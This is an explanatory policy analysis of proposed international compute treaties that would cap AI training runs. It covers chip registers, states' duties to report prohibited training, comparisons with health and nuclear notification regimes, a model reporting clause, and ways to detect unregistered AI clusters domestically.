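# Reporting and detecting prohibited large-scale AI computing: the duties of states under a compute treaty

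## Compute limits and the operations a treaty would prohibit

A compute treaty is an international agreement that limits the computing power developers may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems. No such treaty is in force. Existing drafts would all cap the size of any training run, require declarations of where large collections of AI chips are, and oblige every state that joins (a state party) to stop and report violations.

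Two draft treaties have shaped the discussion. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, and Akash Wasil wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), using the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), or the MIRI draft, is much longer and comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Both drafts aim to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, before people know how to control it.

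### Training compute and the hardware behind it

An AI model consists largely of numerical parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic steps this takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). A run of 10^24 FLOP contains a trillion trillion steps. FLOP measures the amount of work, while FLOP per second measures how fast a machine does it.

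Ordinary processors are far too slow for large runs, so developers use AI chips, which carry out many simple multiplications at once. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, made by the American firm Nvidia. It performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Because owners mix chips of different makes, the MIRI draft expresses capacity in H100-equivalents. For example, seven chips that are each two and a half times as fast as an H100 count as 17.5 H100-equivalents.

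Developers connect chips into a cluster so that the chips can work together on one model, and they house clusters in data centers, which supply power and cooling. The same hardware can also run finished models for users, which is called inference. The MIRI draft leaves inference on existing models legal, so a building full of busy AI chips is not by itself evidence of a violation.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate compute in advance, and an inspector can check the estimate against the hardware, since the number of chips and the days they run determine the maximum possible compute. The chips are also specialized and expensive, frontier training takes thousands of them, and few firms make them, with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC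 in the lead. Algorithms and data are harder to control because anyone can copy them onto a drive.

Compute is a proxy for ability, though, and becomes a less reliable one over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, and the size of cluster worth monitoring would shrink accordingly. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

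Both drafts therefore allow the ceiling to change. Miotti's text requires the state parties to review it at least once a year. The MIRI draft lets the head of the treaty body (the international organization that receives declarations and coordinates inspections) change it immediately if delay would be dangerous, but only for thirty days. After that, the United States and China, the founding members of the governing council, must both agree to the change. The MIRI draft also restricts the research that produces the savings, which is probably its most contentious provision.

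### How long a run takes

The duration of a run follows from a simple formula:

time = FLOP limit / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that it sustains in practice. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic when they estimate the cost of training runs.

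The largest cluster that the MIRI draft would let anyone keep outside declared facilities is 16 H100s. In 8-bit arithmetic each chip performs 1.978 × 10^15 operations per second, so at 50 percent utilization the 16 together perform about 1.58 × 10^16 per second. At that speed they would reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins in the draft, in about 7.3 days, and the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about two years. In 16-bit arithmetic both times double.

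| Number of H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Approximate price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | $500,000 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | $3.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | $31 million |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | $310 million |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 0.1 days (2.8 hours) | $3.1 billion |

The prices scale up Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s in 2025 and exclude buildings, networks and power. The times for the biggest clusters are probably too short, because utilization tends to fall when more machines have to exchange data. But even at 25 percent utilization, 10,000 chips would take only 2.3 days.

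A state therefore has nearly four months to interrupt a run before it crosses the ceiling if the operator owns 100 chips, and about a day if the operator owns 10,000. With the larger cluster, finding the hardware before the run starts matters far more than detecting the run.

### What the drafts prohibit

Both drafts prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They also require supervision of runs below that limit, starting at 10^21 FLOP in Miotti's draft and 10^22 in the MIRI draft. Under the MIRI draft, a developer in the supervised range needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before starting, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below the supervised range need no permission.

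The ceiling is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, its successor DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. All three date from around 2025, and many of the leading models have no confident public estimate. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. Under the table's assumptions, a firm with 1,000 H100s could repeat the gpt-oss-120B run in about two months. The MIRI team deliberately set the ceiling below the frontier to leave a margin for better algorithms.

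The two drafts treat existing models very differently. Miotti's text prohibits the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of systems above the ceiling. Read literally, this means someone with a copy of gpt-oss-120B on a hard drive would be in breach. Scher and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop people from using models already released openly, so they instead limit further training of such models to 10^23 FLOP.

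That lower limit creates a problem for their design. They argue that the cap on unmonitored clusters makes an illegally large run on them too slow to be feasible. This is plausible for training a new model, which would take 16 H100s two years, but not for retraining an old one, because the same chips reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

The drafts also count operations differently. The MIRI draft uses the higher of the 16-bit equivalent and the raw number of operations in the developer's chosen format, so 8-bit operations count in full. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do most large-scale training in shorter formats, so under Miotti's definition the parties would need a conversion rule to determine whether a run had exceeded the threshold.

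The MIRI draft defines a covered cluster as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s, where the chips sit in one place, connect at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a job together. Two servers with eight H100s each are within the limit, but adding a third in the same building creates a covered cluster. Every covered cluster must be in a facility that the state party has declared to the treaty body. A site with an unregistered covered cluster is an undeclared facility and violates the treaty, even if its chips have never trained anything. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues for a halt, has a version of these definitions without the memory limit. The right number of chips is still disputed.

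Unauthorized development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove a motive. The treaty body can approve exceptions for uses such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations, including runs above 10^24 FLOP, so an investigator who finds a very large run must check whether it had permission.

### Who is hiding what

Three situations recur in any discussion of these duties, and they differ in who is able to uncover the violation.

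A private group, such as a company, a research laboratory or a criminal organization, may assemble a covered cluster and keep it off the register. The government of the territory is then the natural investigator. It has legal powers over the people and the premises, and it breaches the ban itself only if it takes part or lets the training continue. Both drafts would also require it to report what it finds, but they differ on when that duty begins and who receives the report.

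A state may instead hide its own facility. The officials who know about the site are the ones who would have to report it, so that state's reporting duty achieves nothing and other governments have to find the site from outside. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state facilities probably do not exist today, but that this could change as governments recognize what superintelligence would mean for their rivalries. They give that possibility as a reason not to delay an agreement.

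An operator may also run a prohibited job in a declared facility, with or without the government's knowledge. A hardware register shows where the chips are but not what they are computing. The MIRI draft has states update their registers every 90 days, but a declared site with 10,000 H100s could cross the ceiling in little more than a day. The draft envisages tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that would distinguish training from inference. Until these exist, it relies on inspectors with continuing physical access.

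### The argument over a halt

Scher and colleagues argue that a model's behavior emerges from training rather than from code that developers write line by line, and that nobody can reliably read or set its goals. Nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce a dangerous system either, so the compute limit has to be well below the level that might be dangerous. If a dangerous system already existed, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. A halt in one country would gain little, because they estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Miotti starts from the same problem among companies, which keep racing even though they acknowledge the danger.

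Many people with influence over AI reject this conclusion, including some who share the worry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote on November 30, 2026 that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He instead proposed a slower pace, with a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

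The worry about authoritarian states is strongest when one side can evade the halt, so its strength depends a good deal on how well states could detect evasion. His other two reasons would hold even if detection were perfect.

Governments have mostly sided against a ban on superintelligence. In September, more than 70 British lawmakers from both houses of Parliament asked their government to support one. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that the US senator plans to reintroduce a bill in January 2027 that would suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements, and would permanently outlaw superintelligence. As a national law, it would place no duties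 on other countries.

### The diplomatic position in December 2026

As of December 2026 there is no compute treaty, and the United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have agreed to little beyond talks. On September 25 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the first the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are otherwise nearly identical. The dialogue is meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and another exchange is due in November. The wording contains no training limit, chip register or right of inspection.

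Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump told reporters that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain or when negotiations would start. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Neither KJZZ nor VOA mentions a formal session of the dialogue. The two presidents expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes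 linger*.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The incident channel is the closest thing the two countries have to a reporting duty. Bessent's talks with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng were meant to let each side notify the other of AI-related threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But the investor Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP, The Straits Times' source, that it was still undecided whether the text defines an "incident" and who would handle communications on each side.

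## What a state party would have to report, to whom and how soon

A compute treaty would require each state to declare routinely to the treaty body where its AI chips are and which training runs it intends to allow. It would also require states to report prohibited activity that they find or suspect. The MIRI draft specifies what states must declare, down to the chips' serial numbers, but neither of the two main drafts sets a deadline for reporting a violation.

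### Declaring chips and training runs

Article V of Miotti's draft obliges each state party to report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to "relevant international authorities". It does not specify how many chips count as a large concentration, when the first report is due or which authorities should receive it. The last omission is understandable, since the draft creates no agency and Article VI only obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith about one.

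The same article requires the self-reporting procedure to make it possible to detect secret facilities. Self-reporting alone cannot expose a site that the government itself is hiding, but a complete list lets investigators rule out the declared sites and compare the declared chips with sales records. Outside evaluators might find more, but the draft leaves their access to a future protocol.

The MIRI draft requires each state party to locate its covered clusters, bring them into declared facilities and file a register of them within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. The register lists the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state must update it at least every 90 days. It must also give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, at home or across a border, and the move has to wait for the treaty body's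 approval. In an emergency the state can move chips first and give notice as soon as practicable. Broken chips stay on the register and count as working until the treaty body has certified their destruction.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI cite precedents from arms control. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave each other inventories of their capital ships, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic weapons under the START I treaty of 1991. Scher and colleagues also considered a staggered start, with 10 days to declare data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those above 10,000, and later deadlines for smaller ones. This would match the order in which intelligence services can find the sites, but it might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

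The 90-day interval between updates is long enough to miss a prohibited run. At 50 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, about 130 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. An operator could assemble a cluster of that size just after one update and finish the run before the next, and the state's register would have been accurate on both filing dates. The 14-day notice covers only chips that change hands openly, so it would miss chips gathered without telling the government. Requiring owners to register a new cluster before switching it on would at least make an unregistered cluster illegal from its first day of operation.

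Under the MIRI draft, a state must separately declare any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, including runs by private companies, and supply the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has similar duties but counts a run as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this period without limit, but if it is overloaded, it could still approve runs that nobody had examined. The MIRI draft avoids this by requiring written approval.

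The two versions also differ on confidentiality. In the book's version, the agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, and then gives all parties enough to judge the case. In the MIRI draft, the treaty body routinely shares information about declared runs with the United States and China. This suits those two governments, but other states would be giving their companies' training methods to their two strongest competitors.

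States could begin making some declarations before any cap exists. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes an early stage in which the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs in advance and periodically disclose the hardware behind their most consequential systems. They would negotiate limits later.

### Reporting a violation

Miotti's draft has two overlapping clauses on violations. Article II(5) requires each state party to monitor AI development through regulation, to investigate credible threats, and to report to the United Nations Security Council anyone it suspects of developing or using "highly dangerous" AI systems, or of trying to do so. Article VIII requires it to report evidence of dangerous AI development and any suspected noncompliance with the treaty.

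Read literally, Article II(5) requires a state to report every suspicion to the Security Council but to investigate only the credible ones, so the Council could receive rumors that no official had checked. The clause refers to an "individual or group", which is an odd description of a foreign government. It also leaves "highly dangerous" undefined. The nearest definition covers human-level AI, superintelligence and systems that pose severe security risks, so a company that trained an unremarkable model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have broken the cap without clearly falling under Article II(5).

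Article VIII would cover that company, because exceeding the cap is noncompliance, but it doesn't say who should receive the report. The preceding paragraph creates a hotline between national leaders, which may be the intended channel, though a head of government would be an odd first recipient for a report about an unregistered server room. The article also requires civilian AI developers to report suspected noncompliance through a separate channel, so a company that suspected a competitor would have to report it.

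The corresponding clause in the MIRI draft is narrower. Under Article IV, a state party that discovers a training run above the thresholds, by whatever means, must report it to the treaty body and halt it. The run may resume only with the treaty body's approval. The clause appears among the rules for supervised runs, so it probably covers an unapproved run above 10^22 FLOP as well as one above the ceiling.

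This duty begins when a state discovers a training run, so a state that only suspects one does not have to report it. Finding hardware alone does not trigger the duty either. If police found 200 H100s in a warehouse, connected but switched off, the state would have to bring the undeclared facility into compliance and enter the cluster in its register, but it would have no training run to report. The next register update could be up to 90 days away.

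The agreement covers violations abroad in even less detail. The duty to halt a run makes sense only where the state has authority, and Article XI merely permits a state to raise concerns about another party. A government could therefore know of a prohibited run in a neighboring country and say nothing without clearly breaching the agreement.

### No duty to look abroad

A duty to report discoveries achieves little if a state is free not to look. Under the MIRI draft, each state must locate all covered clusters within its own territory and make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and accumulation of chips there. For monitoring abroad, Article X says that each state party "uses" its national technical means, meaning its satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, but the commentary explains that this does not impose a duty to surveil. Parties may not interfere with each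 other's monitoring, and the draft encourages but does not require them to help detect dangerous activity in countries outside the agreement.

Scher and colleagues argue against giving the treaty body an intelligence service good enough to reassure every state. They say this would be unprecedented and seems unnecessary, because superintelligence would threaten all states, so they already have a strong incentive to watch each other.

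The first is a good argument against an international spy agency, but not against a duty on states that already have satellites. The second explains why a state would look for hidden sites, but not why it would tell anyone about them. A government that learned of a site by intercepting messages might lose that source if it reported the site. It might prefer to sabotage the site quietly, or keep the knowledge for a negotiation. The incentive is also weakest in governments that doubt the danger, which may be the most willing to tolerate a hidden project.

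MIRI's *Summary* describes Article X as setting out states' responsibilities to communicate relevant findings. The article itself provides for a division to receive such findings but does not explicitly require states to send them. It also requires the treaty body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so if Japan reported a suspected Chinese site, China would receive the report. The draft protects whistleblowers' identities and other confidential information, but it does not explain how this fits with unfiltered sharing.

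There is a good case for leaving surveillance abroad voluntary, because most states have few means of conducting it and a treaty duty might serve as a pretext for ordinary espionage. Reporting information a government already has takes much less effort than gathering it, so a treaty can leave this surveillance voluntary and still require states to share what they find.

### What governments now hear from AI companies

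A state can report only what its officials know, and few states now require AI companies to tell them much. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it covers outside the European Union has a binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents. Brazil and Japan have reporting duties that apply to public bodies. South Korea requires financial companies to report AI incidents that could become a systemic risk. Several other jurisdictions handle AI incidents through reporting systems set up for cyberattacks, data breaches, financial crime or online safety.

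Where AI companies do have a duty to report incidents, it usually begins once harm has happened. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident definitions in the EU's AI Act and in SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, both of which mostly require harm. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's parameters counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A prohibited training run may harm nobody while it is under way, so these definitions would usually not cover it.

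The AI Act contains something closer to a compute declaration. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. That threshold is ten times the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the treaty drafts, and 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in two weeks. The Commission also depends on the provider's own figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the three jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect undisclosed runs.

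A treaty would need supporting domestic laws. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which proposes a conditional AI safety treaty, would have states require cloud providers to identify their customers and file reports. It would also require companies to report harm caused by AI. The requirement on cloud providers matters more for a compute cap, because a provider can see an unusually large order before training starts.

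### Comparable duties and how states have met them

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every state, are the most developed model. Article 6 requires a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event in its territory that may constitute an international public health emergency. The state has up to 48 hours to assess an urgent event and must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it risks spreading internationally and whether it risks leading to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. The questions don't apply to a few diseases. Gomez and colleagues note that a state must report smallpox or SARS regardless of the number of cases.

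Under Article 9 of the International Health Regulations, a state must also, as far as practicable, inform the WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a health risk outside its territory that could spread internationally. But the evidence must be exported or imported cases, disease carriers or contaminated goods. A similar rule in a compute treaty would cover a smuggled shipment of AI chips, but not a satellite picture of a foreign data center.

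States have a mixed record of reporting disease outbreaks promptly. On December 31, 2019, the WHO's office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the local health commission's website. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received it on January 3, although the International Health Regulations require at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Prompt reporting can also harm the state that reports. South Africa reported the Omicron variant to the WHO on November 24, 2021, and within days many countries had restricted travel from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. A state that found an illegal computing cluster might likewise expect that reporting it would bring inspections and restrictions.

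Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986 because the Soviet Union had failed to promptly report the Chernobyl accident. The reactor exploded on April 26, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only on April 28, after a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. The convention requires a state to notify potentially affected states "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and to inform the IAEA itself. This duty covers accidents at facilities under the state's jurisdiction or control if a release may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety.

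That last condition leaves much to the judgment of the state that had the accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. The French nuclear safety institute IRSN estimated that it came from somewhere between the Volga and the Urals, but no state acknowledged a release and Russia denied an accident. Because concentrations in the rest of Europe were low, a responsible state could have argued that the convention required no notice at all. A numerical threshold in a compute treaty would make that argument harder.

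Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, imposed duties on states without a treaty. It obliges all states to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control related materials. Because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it binds states that never agreed to it. Its reporting provision is weaker. It calls on states to describe their laws and other measures within six months, but doesn't require them to notify anyone when they discover a plot. By April 2006, a year and a half after the deadline, 129 states had submitted a first report and 62 had not. Many governments had too few staff to write one, which would be a worse problem for a register due every 90 days.

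General international law adds a duty that applies even without a treaty or a resolution. In the Corfu Channel case, which arose after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, the International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Albania should therefore have warned approaching ships. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines because it watched the channel too closely for anyone to have laid them unnoticed, though it did not infer this knowledge from Albania's control of the waters alone. It also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel for evidence without permission.

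In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the Court went beyond actual knowledge and held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. That ruling concerned one treaty, so it does not establish the same rule for computing. Without a compute treaty, it would also be hard to show that training a large model violates another state's rights. Once a treaty had created those rights, the Corfu Channel rule would support a duty to warn, and a drafter could write the "should have learned" standard into the text.

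| Duty | Trigger | What the state reports | Where | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, Article II(5) | Suspicion | People developing or using highly dangerous AI | No limit | UN Security Council | None |
| Miotti, Article VIII | Evidence or suspicion | Dangerous development, noncompliance | No limit | Not named | None |
| Scher and colleagues, Article IV | Discovery | Training runs above the thresholds | Not specified | Treaty body | None |
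| Health Regulations, Article 6 | Assessment that an event may be an international emergency | The event and the response | Own territory | WHO | 24 hours after assessment |
| Health Regulations, Article 9 | Evidence | Risks shown by exported or imported cases, carriers or goods | Outside own territory | WHO | 24 hours after receipt, as far as practicable |
| Early Notification Convention | An accident that may affect other states | Its nature, time and place | Facilities under own jurisdiction or control | Affected states and the IAEA | "Forthwith" |
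| Resolution 1540 | None (routine) | Laws and other measures | Own territory | Security Council committee | Six months for the first report |

### The drafter's choices

The duty to report should probably begin when a state has credible information about prohibited computing, provided that the state cannot plead ignorance of what an ordinary search of its own territory would have found. States would more readily accept a duty that required actual knowledge, but they could evade it by not looking. A duty based on suspicion would be triggered too easily, because any busy data center might raise suspicion.

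Reporting only after harm occurs would defeat the purpose. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the danger and its effects. Large clusters clearly leave little time to intervene. Supporters and critics of a halt disagree about whether severe harm is likely, but a state that joined the treaty would have accepted that it is. The third condition also seems to hold, because a chip dealer may know about the hardware and a power company about the electricity, but only the operator knows what the chips are computing.

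A state party should have to report an unregistered cluster even without evidence of a prohibited run. An inspector can count chips in an afternoon, but measuring a run depends on records that the operator controls, and Gomez and colleagues found that a threshold is useless if nobody holds the data needed to apply it. Some reports will concern harmless clusters. MIRI notes that a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about 16 H100s, so early reports would probably include laboratories that had simply failed to register. Runs should be reportable too, because an operator can also exceed the compute cap in a declared facility.

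The full reporting duty is reasonable within a state's own territory, where it has police, courts and tax records. For activity abroad, the duty could apply "as far as practicable", a phrase from the International Health Regulations that would allow for differences in capacity and for the protection of sources. But it should cover any credible information, including satellite images, because a hidden data center, unlike an epidemic, produces no cases that cross borders.

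The Security Council is a poor place to send a first report, because its five permanent members can veto action against themselves and it has no technical staff to tell a training cluster from a bank's data center. It can, however, impose binding measures on every state, including those outside the treaty. China might also favor a UN role. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written jointly by Chinese and foreign experts, proposes a global system centered on the United Nations.

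A treaty body with technical staff could check a report within hours and refer serious cases to the Council. This would be harder if the suspect were one of the two founding powers, the United States and China. The Health Regulations require the WHO to seek verification from the state concerned before acting on outside reports, and let the WHO keep the source confidential only where this is justified. The two powers would be unlikely to join a body that could hide accusations from them. A workable compromise might be to share the accusation with them but withhold the source, though the content of a report will sometimes reveal its source.

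Current reporting deadlines range from one day to several. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that AI providers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, through contact points staffed around the clock. It cites the rule that American laboratories must report an organism's escape from containment within 24 hours. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for large AI models, which allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

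A deadline of 24 hours seems right for a first notice. With 1,000 H100s, it would leave more than ten days to stop a run that had just begun, but with 10,000 it would leave almost no time. A state must therefore halt a run without waiting to report it or to receive an answer. The 24 hours should start when any responsible agency receives the information. If they started with the assessment, as under Article 6 of the Health Regulations, a government could delay the deadline by assessing slowly.

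A duty on states to report their own violations is worth including in the treaty, even though no clause will make a government confess to a secret project it has chosen to run. The ruthenium case suggests that states may stay silent about much smaller matters. But some violations will come from a military laboratory or a state-owned company acting without approval, and the leadership may welcome a lawful way to disclose them. If the government conceals the project, its failure to report is a separate breach that other states can establish without proving who ordered the training. The EU code's principle that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing would make disclosure easier, as long as it does not also excuse the violation.

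### A model clause

A clause built from these choices could read as follows.

1. A state party that receives credible information about an undeclared facility, or about a prohibited run that is planned, under way or complete, shall notify the treaty body within 24 hours. The period begins when any competent agency of the state receives the information.
2. If the facility or run is in its territory or under its control, the state party shall immediately secure the hardware and halt the run, without waiting for a reply. This applies equally to its own agencies, armed forces and state-owned companies.
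3. If the facility or run is elsewhere, the state party shall give notice as far as practicable. It may withhold details that would reveal a source or a method of collection.
4. The first notice shall give the location, the estimated number of chips, the suspected operator and the basis for the report, as far as the state party knows them. A fuller account shall follow within five days.
5. Each state party shall maintain a contact point that is available at all hours, and shall require chip sellers, cloud providers and data center operators in its territory to report such information to it without delay.
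6. A notice is not an admission of a breach and does not excuse one. A state party may not plead ignorance of a facility or run in its territory that it would have found with reasonable diligence.

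## Finding unregistered clusters within a state's own territory

A state can claim reasonable diligence only if some authority has looked for unregistered clusters. That authority would collect declarations from owners, compare them with sales records, check electricity connections and cloud customers, and visit sites where the records don't match. Much of this resembles the work of a tax office. The smallest covered clusters are hard to find because they can fit in a back room.

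### Declarations and sales records

The authority first orders everyone who holds a covered cluster to declare its address and the chips' serial numbers. It should probably demand the same from data center operators, since many companies keep their servers in buildings they don't own. A company could then hide a cluster in one of those buildings only with the operator's help.

Sales records come next. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of them from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from firms that build the chips into servers, such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. The authority needs both, because a chip maker may know only which server company bought its chips. It can then work out how many chips remain unexplained:

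unexplained chips = delivered − declared − exported − destroyed − held legally in small sets

Suppose the records show 40,000 H100s delivered to a country. Owners have declared 37,500, exporters have papers showing that 1,200 left the country, officials have watched 300 being destroyed, and 400 sit in sets too small to declare. That leaves 600 unaccounted for, or 1.5 percent of deliveries. These chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in about 20 days.

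Nuclear inspectors draw up a similar balance, but they have to measure powders and liquids that stick in pipes. Chips can be counted individually and usually carry serial numbers, so good records would identify the missing 600 and their last known buyer. Records from resellers will be worse, and smuggled chips won't appear in them at all. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year. They add that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally.

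### Electricity, cloud customers and site visits

Electricity records can help find large clusters but are unlikely to reveal the smallest ones. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts. Ten thousand of them need 7 megawatts, excluding the rest of the servers and cooling, and a power company would know about a connection of that size before the building opened. Sixteen need about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car can draw.

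A group may also rent chips. Cloud providers already record the type of hardware, the chip-hours and the network connections for billing, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* grades these records as usable now. One proposal it reviews would have providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 281,000 H100-hours under the usual assumptions, so a provider might send its first warning at 70,000, about a quarter of the total. A customer who splits the run among several providers could stay below that figure at each one. To catch this, the authority has to combine the providers' reports, which works only if the providers have verified each customer's identity and ownership.

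Inspectors then visit the sites that remain unexplained. Scher and colleagues note that a data center is unmistakable from the inside, so inspectors can quickly tell whether a site is one. They can then check the serial numbers of all the chips, or of a random sample, against the register.

Inspectors may need a court order to enter a site. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. They can get one by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. A mismatch between sales records and declarations should easily meet that standard.

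### Registration, licensing and inducements

Registration lets an owner keep a cluster as long as the authority knows about it. Under licensing, the owner needs permission first, and the authority can attach conditions or withdraw the license. The MIRI draft combines the two, with registration for existing clusters and prior approval for later chip transfers.

A national law could sensibly do the same. If existing owners needed a license, the authority would have to process many applications before it knew who had the chips, and anyone who feared a refusal would have a reason not to apply. A license works better for new purchases, because a seller can refuse to deliver without one, so the cluster is never built. US courts have also allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated trades, including licensed gun dealing, though it is uncertain whether they would treat AI chips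 the same way.

Licensing fails if officials only check paperwork. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported that its staff had invented a company and obtained a license for radioactive materials from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within 28 days. They altered the license, and two suppliers agreed to sell them more than the original allowed. They also applied to Maryland's regulator, but withdrew the application when it said it would visit the premises first. A chip authority should visit the site before issuing a license, and sellers should confirm each license with the authority.

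A chip authority would regularly use undercover operations. Its officers could pose as buyers to test whether dealers ask for a license, or as sellers to find out who is trying to assemble a cluster secretly. Courts in many countries limit how far officers may go in encouraging a crime, so the authority would need clear rules before starting these operations.

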